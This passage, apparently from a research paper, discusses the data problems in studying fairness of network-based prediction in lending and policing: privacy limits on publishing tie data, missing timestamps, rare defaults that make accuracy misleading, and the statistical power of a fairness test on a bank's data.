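None of the public datasets in the table has both real ties and an outcome in lending or justice. One reason is that such data can be too sensitive to publish. Chicago's police department shared records that included co-arrest links with RAND researchers, who couldn't publish them for this reason, and the published list has no ties. Removing names may not make a network safe to publish, because a person's pattern of connections can identify them.

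The standard datasets also lack dates for ties and outcomes, so researchers can't check whether a contact's default was known before the lender had to decide. That uncertainty is also the main weakness of the payment study. A fixed graph can't show people dropping contacts to improve their scores, as they do in Wei and colleagues' model, or police creating new edges by making more arrests. A real lender sees only part of the network, because a bank doesn't know whether a customer's contacts at other banks have defaulted.

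Defaults are also much rarer in the bank's data, at under 1% of customers compared with 22% of clients in Credit Defaulter. A model that predicted no defaults would be 99.2% accurate on the bank's data, so accuracy would be even less informative there than on the research datasets.

The bank's data would still allow a far better test of fairness than the small public tables. About 19,900 of its customers defaulted, compared with 300 bad risks in German Credit. If the defaulters were split evenly between two groups and a model detected 40% of them, the gap between the groups' detection rates would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, or somewhat more because connected customers tend to default together. Banks already hold customers' ages, so they could measure the gap between age groups without collecting new data.
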